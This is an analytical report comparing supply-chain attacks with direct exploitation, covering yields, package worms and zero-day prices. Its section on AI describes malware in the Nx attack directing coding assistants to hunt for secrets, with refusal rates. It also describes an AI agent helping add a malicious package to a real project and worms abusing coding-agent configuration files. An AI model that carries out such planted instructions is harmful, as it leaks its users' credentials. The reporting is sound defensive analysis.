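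Some attackers also knew whom they wanted from the start. This is clearly true of the Bybit theft, probably true of ShadowHammer, and may be partly true of SolarWinds. Before releasing SUNBURST, the SolarWinds attackers may have copied data from the company's customer portal, which held customers' names and the MAC addresses of their Orion servers. The company could not determine what was in the files the attackers took. With the portal data, the attackers could have looked up which agencies used Orion before deciding whether to tamper with it.

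Prior knowledge of the target best explains Bybit and ShadowHammer, but it poorly explains 3CX and DAEMON Tools, where the attackers collected details from many machines before choosing. In those two cases, a shortage of staff or a fear of discovery would each lead the attackers to enter only a few networks. Their behaviour would differ only if they learned that they were about to be caught. A team held back only by fear of discovery would then enter many more networks, which a short-staffed team could not do.

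### Could investigators have missed most of the victims?

The yields in the table include only the victims that somebody found, and some are certainly too low. Kaspersky saw Notepad++ victims in four countries, while Vanderlee and Carrera report affected organisations in two others, South Korea and France, so each probably saw only part of the total. Mandiant expected "many more victims" to emerge after the 3CX attack. The "fewer than ten" figure covers only what Kaspersky had observed when it published, according to a news report quoted in Schneier on Security's *North Korea Hacking Cryptocurrency Sites with 3CX Exploit*. Neuberger warned that the government might find more SolarWinds victims, and that US intelligence agencies could see very little of private networks.

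But two of the estimates do not depend on victims noticing anything. The figure of 40 for CCleaner comes from the attackers' server records. SolarWinds based its estimate on a sample of DNS data, the records computers leave when they look up an internet address. These records indicated that very few of the infected servers with internet access had communicated with the attackers' control server. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number and was extrapolating from a sample, but US government figures are similar. Even if the true yield were ten times as high, the attackers would have entered only about one in 18 of the customers who downloaded the update.

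Undercounting also affects the ratios less than the totals when both numbers come from one company's data. Kaspersky missed DAEMON Tools users who did not run its products, but it missed them in both the reach and the yield. The ratio would be badly wrong only if the attackers treated Kaspersky's customers differently from other users.

A more serious problem is that some harm occurs without a second stage. Every machine that ran the 3CX data collector may have had its browser history stolen, but the table counts none of them as yield. Many of the companies entered in the SolarWinds campaign made technology products, which Neuberger said the attackers could use for further intrusions. Any victims reached that way would be hard to trace back to Orion.

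### Reach as a by-product

In most of these attacks, the reach depended mainly on how many people used the product and where in the supply chain the attackers had gained control. The 18,000 SolarWinds downloads reflect Orion's popularity and are weak evidence of how many organisations the attackers wanted to enter. NotPetya was different because its attackers aimed to destroy, and every additional infected machine added to the damage.

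The small number of organisations the attackers entered weakens a common argument for the efficiency of supply-chain attacks. Herr and colleagues write that directly compromising even a tenth as many organisations at once would take enormous effort, and conclude that the supplier route is incredibly cost-effective. But a tenth of 18,000 is 1,800, and the attackers entered fewer than 100 through Orion. It is fairer to compare the effort of compromising Orion with that of breaking into those organisations directly, and the same group reached other victims in the campaign without Orion.

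Infecting customers they never entered may still have had some value for the attackers. Kapourellos and Eckels describe these infections as access that the attackers could follow up at their discretion, depending on what they wanted to collect. If Moscow had become interested in another Orion customer in the summer of 2020, the attackers might already have had a way in. Getting that access would have taken almost no extra work, because everyone who downloaded the update received the tampered version.

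## Does direct exploitation reach as many victims?

Several times since 2021, attackers have exploited a single widely used product and reached hundreds or thousands of organisations within days or weeks. These attacks are evidence against the common view, reflected in Herr and colleagues' argument for the supplier route, that only a supplier gives an attacker access to thousands of victims at once.

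### Exchange and SharePoint

In 2021, attackers exploited a set of flaws in Exchange, the email server software that many organisations run on their own machines. The first known attacks were on 3 January, and Microsoft released fixes 58 days later, on 2 March. At first, a few spies used the flaws quietly. Shortly before the fixes came out, more groups began planting web shells on almost any vulnerable server they could find.

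Nearly 400,000 Exchange servers were reachable from the internet at the time. Krebs on Security, relying on unnamed sources, reported that attackers had hacked at least 30,000 organisations in the United States alone. ESET had a lower but firmer count, based on data from its own products, of more than 5,000 servers with web shells. It also identified at least ten groups that had used the flaws.

Like a first-stage implant, a web shell on an email server gives the intruder a way in but does little until somebody comes back to use it. Nobody knows how many of the 30,000 organisations the attackers came back to. Direct exploitation, like supply-chain compromise, can therefore reach more victims than the attackers go on to exploit.

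A similar but smaller wave of attacks hit SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, in July 2025. Mass exploitation of a new flaw began on 18 July, and Microsoft started releasing fixes two days later. The Dutch company Eye Security scanned thousands of servers and found that attackers had compromised more than 400 of them. The three flaws Mandiant most often found attackers exploiting in 2025 were this one, the SAP one and one in Oracle's business software. All three were zero-days in internet-facing applications, and attackers could exploit them without logging in.

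### Cl0p and file-transfer software

Cl0p is an extortion group that repeatedly attacks file-transfer software, which organisations use to exchange large or sensitive files. Emsisoft's *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach* lists campaigns against Accellion's appliances in 2020 and 2021, Serv-U (a SolarWinds product unconnected with the Orion attack) in 2021, and GoAnywhere and MOVEit in 2023. In late 2024, FIN11, a criminal group linked to Cl0p, exploited two flaws in Cleo's file-transfer products.

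The MOVEit thefts began by 27 May 2023, and the software's maker released a fix on 31 May. Cl0p copied files from hundreds of MOVEit servers. By June 2024, Emsisoft had counted 2,773 affected organisations and 95.8 million people, though it counted some people more than once and relied partly on Cl0p's own list of victims for the number of organisations.

Most of these organisations didn't run the server that Cl0p attacked. According to TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*, 1,690 of the 2,098 victims known in September 2023 lost data through a third party, which leaves 408 that Cl0p attacked directly. One breach, at the National Student Clearinghouse, exposed data from nearly 900 American colleges and universities.

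MOVEit's total is so large because Cl0p directly exploited service providers that held many other organisations' files. Cl0p did not then attack the providers' customers, so the campaign does not meet ENISA's test for a supply-chain attack. Cl0p broke into about 400 organisations, far fewer than the 2,773 counted as victims.

File-transfer servers suit this kind of theft because the valuable files are already on the exposed machine. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said that as far as the agency knew, the attackers took only what the application was storing when they got in. Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, they did not need to explore each victim's network, so a small group could steal from hundreds of organisations at once. Emsisoft suggests that Cl0p increasingly steals files without encrypting anything so that it can reach as many victims as possible before a fix comes out.

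In 2025, attackers using Cl0p's name exploited a zero-day in Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use for finance and other business records. CrowdStrike dates the first known exploitation to 9 August. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers began sending extortion emails in late September, and Oracle confirmed the zero-day only after that. A fix was available by 6 October, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Oracle E-Business Suite* (2025). The attackers therefore had about eight weeks before the fix, far longer than at MOVEit. Even so, Google's chief threat analyst told The Hacker News (2025) that the campaign had affected dozens of organisations, compared with hundreds in some earlier Cl0p campaigns.

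### React and PHP

React is free code that programmers use to build websites. On 3 December 2025, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-55182, that let anyone run commands on servers using certain React components. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* describes attempts to exploit it within hours of the disclosure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that scans found potentially vulnerable code at more than 165,000 internet addresses.

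The number of known victims was far smaller. Unit 42 counted more than 60 organisations, according to CyberScoop, and Microsoft's *Defending against the CVE-2025-55182 React2Shell vulnerability in React Server Components* (2025) reports several hundred compromised machines. Microsoft could see tens of thousands of devices running React applications, so attackers compromised roughly one in a hundred of them. Each company sees only part of the internet, and both published their counts within two weeks of the disclosure, so the final totals were probably higher.

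Two PHP flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, became public on 21 October 2026. They looked much more dangerous because a large share of the world's websites run on PHP. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cloudflare saw millions of attempts by the day after the announcement. Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen no attempt succeed.

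A week after the fix, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both against decoy servers that GreyNoise had set up. The main exception was a campaign by suspected Chinese attackers, described in Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). The attackers used the PHP flaws to run commands on firewalls, then a Linux flaw to take full control. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) reports 24 compromised firewalls, while The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers.

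Early patching and the temporary shutdowns may have prevented something worse, but the flaws were also hard to exploit. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP set-up. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, the security company Trail of Bits had built a working exploit for standard servers but kept it private. In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

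| Campaign | From first known use to fix | Exposed systems | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange, 2021 | 58 days | nearly 400,000 servers | an estimated 30,000 or more US organisations |
| MOVEit, 2023 | at least 4 days | several thousand servers | 2,773 organisations, most of them through a third party |
| SharePoint, 2025 | about 2 days | thousands of servers | more than 400 systems |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | about 8 weeks | no figure | dozens of organisations |
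| React, 2025 | no known use before disclosure | over 165,000 internet addresses | more than 60 organisations |
| PHP, 2026 | 4 days, with no known success | a large share of all websites | about 25 machines, besides decoys |

### The two routes on five measures

| Measure | Direct exploitation | Supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Exchange: 30,000 or more US organisations | SolarWinds: up to 18,000 customers. CCleaner: 1.6 million machines |
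| Yield | MOVEit: about 400 organisations entered | SolarWinds: fewer than 100 customers. CCleaner: 40 machines |
| Speed | MOVEit: hundreds of servers in a short burst | SolarWinds: at least 14 months from break-in to release |
| Length of access | MOVEit: days. Oracle: up to 8 weeks before the fix | NetSarang: 17 days. SolarWinds: about 9 months |
| Selectivity | attackers choose which servers to attack | every recipient gets the first stage, and few get the second |

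An attacker still has to attack a vulnerable server, whereas a machine that has installed a tampered update is already running the attacker's code. The 18,000 SolarWinds customers who installed the tampered update are therefore better compared with the 30,000 organisations where attackers exploited Exchange than with the 400,000 vulnerable Exchange servers.

Direct exploitation can compromise a much larger share of the targets it reaches than supply-chain compromise does. If "several thousand" MOVEit servers means 3,000 to 5,000, Cl0p got into between one in seven and one in twelve, compared with about one in 180 for SolarWinds. The difference probably has more to do with the attackers' aims than with the route. Other methods can also yield many victims. CERT-EU describes a group that used phone calls to trick staff at more than 90 organisations into giving it access to their Salesforce data.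 The SolarWinds attackers entered about as many organisations through Orion.

Comparing speed is less fair, because outsiders can often date a break-in at a supplier but rarely know how long somebody spent finding a zero-day. Attackers can skip that work by waiting for a fix and working backwards from it to the flaw, as researchers did after WordPress, the website software, fixed a critical flaw in July 2026. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that exploit code was circulating by 18 or 19 July, a day or two after the first clear attack attempt.

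Patching does not always end an attacker's access. Installing the Exchange patches did not remove web shells that were already there, and in April 2021 the FBI obtained court approval to delete them from hundreds of American servers. Cl0p did not need lasting access once it had copied its victims' files, but spies generally want it, whether they broke in directly or through a supplier.

Direct exploitation also lets attackers be selective from the start. The group that attacked firewalls through PHP, for example, could leave everyone else alone.

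### When a flaw works like a shared supplier

Every vulnerable copy of a program contains the same flaw, so attackers can use one exploit against thousands of organisations, much as they can send one hijacked update to thousands of customers. These organisations in effect share a supplier, the software's maker, but the attackers don't have to break into it.

Direct exploitation reaches more victims when other products contain the vulnerable software or many customers share one copy. PHP2Shell affected firewalls because a manufacturer had built PHP into them. Hosting companies use cPanel to manage websites. SecurityWeek reports that around 1.5 million copies were reachable from the internet when a critical flaw came to light in 2026, and that an attacker who took over one shared server could compromise every website on it.

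Direct exploitation is less able to reach machines inside a network. An attacker on the internet can connect to an exposed Exchange or React server, but usually not to an office PC behind a firewall. A tampered update gets past the firewall because the customer downloads it from inside. It also works against customers who install every fix on time, and those customers may well receive it first.

Differences between servers also matter more for direct exploits than for supply-chain compromises. One researcher's decoys recorded 35 successful PHP2Shell attacks, but SC Media UK notes that he had configured them to make the attack easy. A software company tests its updates to make sure they run on its customers' machines, which also helps an attacker who hides code in one.

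Finally, an attacker can't stop others from exploiting a public flaw. Mandiant lists four campaigns by different groups that used the React flaw, so no single attacker had access to all of its victims. With a tampered update, normally only the group that planted the implant can control it.

### Organisations and machines

Direct exploitation has reached more organisations than supply-chain compromise, because the estimate for Exchange exceeds even the upper limit for SolarWinds. This ranking depends on unnamed sources for the Exchange estimate, since ESET could confirm web shells on only about 5,000 servers. The evidence on yield also favours direct exploitation, but less clearly. Cl0p took data belonging to 2,773 organisations through MOVEit, while Kaseya said that the ransomware attack through its software affected fewer than 1,500 businesses. If the MOVEit count includes only the roughly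 400 organisations that Cl0p entered directly, the Kaseya attack may well have had more victims.

Since 2017, supply-chain compromise has reached more machines than direct exploitation. The CCleaner compromise infected 1.6 million computers, far more than any of the direct campaigns above. But worms, which spread from machine to machine by themselves, can reach as many. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of PCs through a Windows flaw, weak passwords and USB sticks.

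## What have package worms since 2025 changed?

Since September 2025, attackers have released worms that spread between software packages through public registries such as npm and PyPI, rather than between PCs as Conficker did. These worms can poison hundreds of packages in a few hours, and criminals were behind some of the largest. Supply-chain compromise is therefore no longer mainly the work of state-linked groups that spend months inside one company.

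### How a package worm spreads

The cycle starts when a programmer, or a server that builds software automatically, installs a poisoned package. The package usually works normally, but it also runs malicious code that searches the machine for passwords, keys and access tokens. Some of these tokens can be used to publish packages, and the worm uses them to add itself to every package the victim can publish. When other people install the new versions, the cycle repeats on their machines.

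The attackers need to break into only the first account themselves. After that, the worm can use a single stolen token to publish malicious releases of every package the token's owner maintains, as Microsoft explains in its analysis of one such worm.

A package worm meets ENISA's definition of a supply-chain attack because it attacks one publisher after another and uses each to reach that publisher's users. The look-alike packages of 2020 did not meet that definition.

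### From Nx to MemTensor

The series began with a non-worm attack on Nx, a software build tool with about 6 million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks on GitHub, where many programmers store their code, and stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the project's own account, the malicious versions stayed online for four hours.

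The code copied secrets from each machine into a new public repository (a project folder) on the victim's own GitHub account. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users leaked over 2,000 different working secrets. The attackers then used some of the leaked tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

On 8 September 2025, an attacker tricked a well-known developer into giving up access to an npm account and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* puts their combined downloads at over 2.5 billion a week. The code tried to hijack cryptocurrency payments in victims' browsers. Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* estimates that the versions were available for about two hours. Malicious versions of DuckDB, a database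 package, probably came from the same attacker and stayed available for seven to nine hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025).

The first worm in the series, Shai-Hulud, poisoned 195 npm packages. GitHub, which owns npm, learned of it on 14 September 2025. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) credits quick action by GitHub staff and package maintainers with preventing an "endless stream of attacks". But a second version appeared in November, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Supply Chain Attack* counts more than 25,000 affected repositories belonging to about 350 users.

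Between February and May 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked a series of open-source projects. In March it took over an account belonging to the security scanner Trivy. Unit 42 found that the group had replaced 76 of the 77 version labels that projects use to fetch Trivy's add-on for automated builds, so almost anyone who requested a particular version would have received malicious code. According to Security Boulevard's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, a worm called CanisterWorm followed on 20 March, and then compromises of two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and Telnyx.

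Also in March, a North Korean group tricked the maintainer of the axios package, took over the account and released versions that installed a backdoor. npm removed them within three hours, but axios has more than 100 million downloads a week, and Vanderlee and Carrera report that Google helped affected customers in at least 13 countries.

In late April, TeamPCP launched a series of worm attacks called Mini Shai-Hulud. The first attack hit packages from the German software company SAP. Snyk, a security company, recorded two malicious releases at 12:14 and clean replacements at 13:46. On 11 May, the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to Halting Problems' *Mini Shai-Hulud Self-Propagating Software Supply Chain Worm*. Later that month, somebody used a stolen account to publish 639 malicious versions of AntV packages in an hour. People claiming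 to belong to TeamPCP then released the worm's source code, and Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* reports that the group offered a bounty for the largest attack using its tools.

ChainDrop, the largest wave of the summer, followed the 14 July compromise of the AsyncAPI packages that Microsoft (2026) identified. On 4 August, attackers used a maintainer's GitHub account to release malicious versions of keyv, a data-storage package, and ten related packages. They altered the projects' code and let the normal release process publish it, so the malicious versions carried genuine proof of origin. Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026) dates the keyv release to 09:35 and the first public warning to 10:17. By 13:20 the worm had reached 433 more packages. npm had restored a clean version of keyv by about 11:15, but at least two other malicious packages were still online at 18:10.

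By September, npm was scanning new releases before anyone could install them. The scanner still let through four packages containing the worm from the AntV attack, 111 days after that worm was last seen. Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026) notes that security companies had been able to recognise this exact file for months.

On 23 September, attackers released malicious versions of two packages from MemTensor, one on npm and one on PyPI. The malware was designed as a worm, with tools for publishing to both registries using stolen tokens. But Antipov's *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026) reports that researchers had confirmed no infections beyond these two packages, which the registries had cleaned up by 28 September. The May campaign had already hit both registries. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* shows that the attackers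 poisoned Python packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI as well as npm packages.

### Why counts for ChainDrop run from 400 to 1,300

Microsoft counted more than 400 poisoned packages in the ChainDrop attack, but TechRadar's headline was *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Four other reports give figures close to Microsoft's: SecurityWeek's *Over 400 NPM Packages Infected in ChainDrop Supply Chain Attack*, HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack*, and accounts by IT Pro and the security company Integrity360.

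| Source | Packages | Malicious versions |
|---|---|---|
| Likhith | 444 | 2,212 |
| SecurityWeek | 440 | more than 2,200 |
| Integrity360 | 452 | 2,251 |
| HOL | 434 | 1,381 |
| IT Pro | 444 | 1,381 |
| TechRadar | 868 in the article, over 1,300 in the headline | 1,381 |

The headline counts versions as packages. The article quotes the security company Aikido, which had found 868 packages "across 1381 versions". CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) correctly describes the 1,300 as package versions. The 868 is probably also wrong, because it is exactly twice the 434 packages that HOL gives for the same 1,381 versions. Somebody may have counted each package twice.

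Versions outnumber packages because the worm often republished dozens of a package's old versions along with the latest. The 433 packages it reached by itself had 2,201 malicious versions, or about five each. The gap between 1,381 and 2,212 is harder to explain. The worm was still spreading when these counts came out, so Aikido may have stopped counting earlier.

The 2025 figures may also confuse packages with versions. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings From Recent Npm Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) reports more than 500 packages across three incidents, including Nx. If the other two were the chalk and debug compromise and the first Shai-Hulud worm, the total is only about 220 packages. That worm alone had more than 500 malicious versions, which would account for the difference.

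Even an accurate package count is a poor measure of how many publishers the worm got into. Six publishers' namespaces account for 385 of the 433 packages in Likhith's list, and ServiceTitan's alone accounts for 141. A few stolen tokens could therefore have produced most of the total. A company that splits its code into many small packages adds far more to the count than one that publishes a single large package.

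### Monthly installs are not victims

Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) repeats the most widely quoted measure of ChainDrop's size, two billion monthly installs. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* gives 1.3 billion for the packages the worm could reach through the keyv maintainer. Both figures measure the packages' normal popularity. They include downloads of clean versions, and a build server may download the same package many times a day.

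A package's weekly downloads can far exceed the number of victims, as a rough calculation for keyv shows. Likhith gives it 153.7 million downloads a week. The malicious version was available for about 100 minutes, which at an even rate would account for about 1.5 million downloads, or 1% of the weekly figure. Most of those would probably have been of older versions, because the malicious release was numbered 6.0.0 and projects commonly accept automatic updates only within the major version they already use. Some of the machines that did download the malicious version would have blocked code from running during installation.

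Actual infections can still be widespread. Wiz found chalk, debug or one of the other packages in that attack in about 99% of the cloud environments it could see, and the malicious versions in about 10%. That is a remarkable reach for two hours' exposure, though about a tenth of what the packages' popularity would suggest.

### What the attackers gained

| Attack | Normal use of the packages | Time until removal | Known exposure or loss |
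|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 6 million installs a week | 4 hours | over 2,000 secrets from more than 1,700 users |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | over 2.5 billion downloads a week | about 2 hours | about $20 on the first day |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | no figure | no figure | 25,000 repositories, about 350 users |
| axios, March 2026 | over 100 million downloads a week | under 3 hours | affected organisations in at least 13 countries |
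| ChainDrop, August 2026 | about 2 billion installs a month | 100 minutes for keyv, over 7 hours for others | 453 repositories on five accounts |
| MemTensor, September 2026 | no figure | up to 5 days | none confirmed |

The chalk and debug attack had by far the largest potential reach but earned almost nothing. TheJH's *all to steal a couple dollars* (2025) quotes an estimate from the Security Alliance, a group that works on cryptocurrency security, which traced about 5 cents of ether and $20 of another coin to the attacker on the first day. Later thefts may have added to that, but the code could earn money only when someone made a cryptocurrency payment through an affected page. The Nx attackers looked for credentials, which most programmers have, and stole thousands of them despite reaching far fewer machines.

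Stolen credentials can keep working after the malicious packages are removed. Wiz tested the GitHub tokens from the Nx leak more than 24 hours after GitHub had taken down the repositories that exposed them, and almost 90% still worked. The share fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk. More than 40% of the leaked npm tokens, nearly 100 of them, still worked when Wiz published its analysis. The malicious versions of Nx were online for four hours, but anyone who copied the secrets had several days to use them.

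ChainDrop's known yield looks small compared with its reach. Unit 42 found 453 repositories, on only five accounts, that matched the worm's method of leaking data, and saw the worm run in ten environments. Both figures are certainly too low, because Unit 42 sees mainly its own customers and the worm sent stolen data to the attackers' server first, using GitHub only as a fallback. The number of repositories is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since ChainDrop created about 90 per account and the Shai-Hulud 2.0 figures work out to about 70 per user.

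The most valuable proceeds are probably the hardest to count. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP sold stolen credentials directly or worked with ransomware and extortion groups, but they do not give the number of buyers, the prices or the ransoms that followed. If a buyer later breaks in with a purchased token, investigators may well attribute the intrusion to stolen credentials rather than to a supply-chain compromise.

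The $1.4 billion theft from Bybit is far larger than any known loss from a package worm. The worms' total losses must be higher than the record shows, but there is no basis for assuming that they grow in proportion to downloads.

### The parts AI played

AI appears in these attacks in four different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The best-documented change is the use of AI tools already installed on victims' machines. The Nx malware instructed coding assistants such as Claude and Gemini to find files that might contain secrets. Because the results ended up in public repositories, Wiz could measure how well this worked. About half of the victims had at least one such tool. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, default restrictions stopped almost a quarter of Gemini's searches, and many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. The AI search succeeded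 in under a quarter of cases and produced fewer than 100 working secrets from about 20,000 files. Ordinary code in the same malware collected most of the 2,000 or more secrets in the leak.

The attackers rewrote their instructions at least twice during the four hours, and one change led to more refusals. They were evidently experimenting, so the low success rate reflects a first attempt with the tools of August 2025. Other attackers had tried similar methods that summer. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* describes one case, a compromised extension for Amazon's coding assistant.

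The evidence that AI wrote the worms is weak. Microsoft's analysis of ChainDrop explains in detail what the code does but does not identify an AI as its author. Many programmers now write code with AI, so some malware authors probably do too, but finished code rarely shows who or what wrote it. Anyone could copy the Shai-Hulud source code after May 2026, so the many new variants are not evidence of AI authorship. Vanderlee and Carrera expect AI to speed up future attacks on open-source software.

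In at least one reported case, North Korean attackers uploaded malicious packages with cryptocurrency themes, and an AI coding agent then helped write a change that added one of them to a genuine trading project. Vanderlee and Carrera, who cite the case, do not establish whether the agent chose the package or a person asked for it. People also install malicious packages, so one case cannot show that agents are easier to fool without data on how often each does so.

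Finally, attackers have used the configuration files of coding agents to keep their malware running. ChainDrop planted files in projects so that it would start again when a programmer opened the project in the editor Visual Studio Code or began a session with Claude Code. Microsoft, Unit 42 and Likhith all found these files, so the attackers clearly intended this. The effect is less clear. Likhith describes both methods as working, whereas Unit 42 found that only the Visual Studio Code method led to the main malware in the build it examined. None of the three counted how many machines were infected this way. The AI's only role here is to start up, and a conventional editor served the attackers at least as well.

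As far as anyone has established, people, not AI, chose which suppliers to compromise and decided what to do with the access. The worms would have spread without their AI features.

### Have criminals overturned the older picture?

In 2020, criminals attacking package registries relied mostly on look-alike packages. They now take over genuine packages with millions of users, and worms largely automate the search for the next package to compromise. Trent's *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) argues that this pattern became ordinary during 2026. The dates support this, since new worms or waves appeared in March, April, May, August and September.

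Vanderlee and Carrera conclude that package attacks usually need much less planning and fewer resources than tampering with a company's own code or updates, but that researchers discover them much sooner. Criminals have therefore added a fast form of supply-chain compromise alongside the slow one, which is still rare and mostly used for espionage. Discovery within hours is acceptable to criminals who want credentials from any victim, but not to spies who want to read one ministry's email for a year.

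The division between fast criminals and patient states has exceptions. The North Korean group behind the axios attack used the fast method, and Wiz's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* links a later attack on packages for the Rust programming language to the same infrastructure. North Korea's hackers steal money as well as secrets, so their methods may have more to do with stealing money than with working for a state.

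Some attacks on registries are also slower than they look. ChainDrop's operators registered their web addresses on 22 May, more than ten weeks before the attack. They also wrote a separate, quieter routine for the JavaScript client of the search engine OpenSearch, though Unit 42 never saw it run. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers who published only eight malicious packages in three years. Quiet campaigns take longer to find, so the known cases probably make package attacks look faster and noisier than they are.

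Researchers who watch the registries noticed these attacks within hours, but many victims did not, so calling the attacks "noisy" is only partly right. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations after the Nx attack, and most had not known they were affected.

Package worm attacks are getting harder to attribute because the Shai-Hulud code has been released. A new attack that uses it could come from TeamPCP, a competitor or a state-linked group posing as criminals. TechRadar describes ChainDrop as one of several copycat campaigns and variants that followed the release. Counting every Shai-Hulud variant as TeamPCP's work would repeat the mistake of treating ShadowPad as a single attacker.

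The worms also aren't evidence that criminals have turned away from direct exploitation, because nobody has published a count of everything that TeamPCP or ChainDrop's operators attacked over the same period. Supply-chain attacks can themselves begin with direct exploitation. The Nx attackers got their first token by exploiting a flaw in the project's automation, and TeamPCP used similar weaknesses.

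New defences may push attackers to slow down. GitHub's automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. The malicious versions of Nx, chalk, axios and keyv were all removed well within three days. In July 2026, npm also changed its default settings to stop packages from running code during installation. That change would not have stopped the MemTensor malware two months later, which started only when the victim used the software. If most projects adopt a waiting period, attackers who expect to be caught within hours will reach far fewer machines, and criminals will have more reason to stay hidden for days or weeks, as spies already do.

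## What does each route cost the attacker?

Staying hidden for weeks or months takes labour and time, but these are only part of an intrusion's cost. Both routes involve the same five kinds of cost, in very different proportions.

| Cost | Direct exploitation | Supply-chain compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Money | up to millions of dollars for a zero-day, little or nothing for a known flaw | usually little |
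| Skilled labour | finding the flaw and writing the exploit, unless somebody sells or publishes one | getting into the supplier and hiding code in its product |
| Waiting time | hours for a published exploit, unknown for a zero-day | minutes for a stolen token, over two years for XZ Utils |
| Chance of failure | targets may have patched, or the exploit may not work | the supplier or an early customer may notice |
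| Loss on discovery | the exploit, if it was still secret | access to the supplier and through it to every customer |

On either route, the attacker then has to pay for the work inside each victim's network.

### What brokers offer for a zero-day

Some attackers find their own zero-days, while others buy them from brokers, who buy exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments. A few brokers publish the prices they will pay. TrendAI, the business arm of Trend Micro, collected several of these price lists in *Edge Under Siege* in early 2026, including a detailed one from Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates.

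| Target | Crowdfense's published offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, with no action by the user | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phone, with no action by the user | $5 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, with no action by the user | $1 million |
| Apache, Microsoft IIS or WordPress (web servers and websites) | $500,000 |
| Exchange, SharePoint or SAP | $250,000 |
| Cisco, Fortinet or Citrix edge devices | $100,000 |
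| D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear routers | $50,000 |

An exploit for a company's firewall therefore sells for at most a fiftieth of the price of an iPhone exploit. TrendAI argues that state-linked groups use edge-device exploits so much because these exploits are underpriced for the access they give. But the price may be low because these flaws are easier to find. Either way, a group with a modest budget can afford to lose one exploit and buy another.

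These figures are offers to researchers, not sales, and the broker's customers presumably pay more. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, separates offers from sales documented in court records, leaked contracts or well-sourced journalism. The sales include $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit in 2013, $95,000 for a Windows exploit in 2014, and $900,000 that the FBI paid in 2016 for a way into an iPhone. According to the compilation, brokers have paid 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum.

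The best recent evidence comes from the criminal case of Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he sold eight stolen exploit components to Operation Zero, a Russian broker. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes contracts for about $240,000, $2 million and $500,000. In total, his contracts promised more than $4 million, but court documents confirm only that he received more than $1.3 million upfront.

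The $2 million contract matched a price that the broker, Operation Zero, had advertised, yet the compilation cites this case as proof that brokers pay far less than they advertise. Williams received an average of about $162,000 per exploit, whereas *Russian zero-day broker is willing to pay $20M for zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2023) reported that Operation Zero had publicly offered up to $20 million. The comparison is unfair because the $20 million was the maximum for top-tier phone exploits and the $1.3 million may not be all that Williams received.

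Operation Zero paid in instalments, and the later ones generally depended on the exploit still working, so the seller bore part of the risk that the software's maker would fix the flaw. For the $500,000 exploit, it agreed to pay $300,000 first and $100,000 on each of two later dates.

The exploits' owner, Trenchant, lost much more than Williams received. Williams admitted that his thefts had cost the company $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The court later set restitution at $10 million, Zero Day reports. An exploit's sale price can therefore be far lower than its owner's loss when it leaks.

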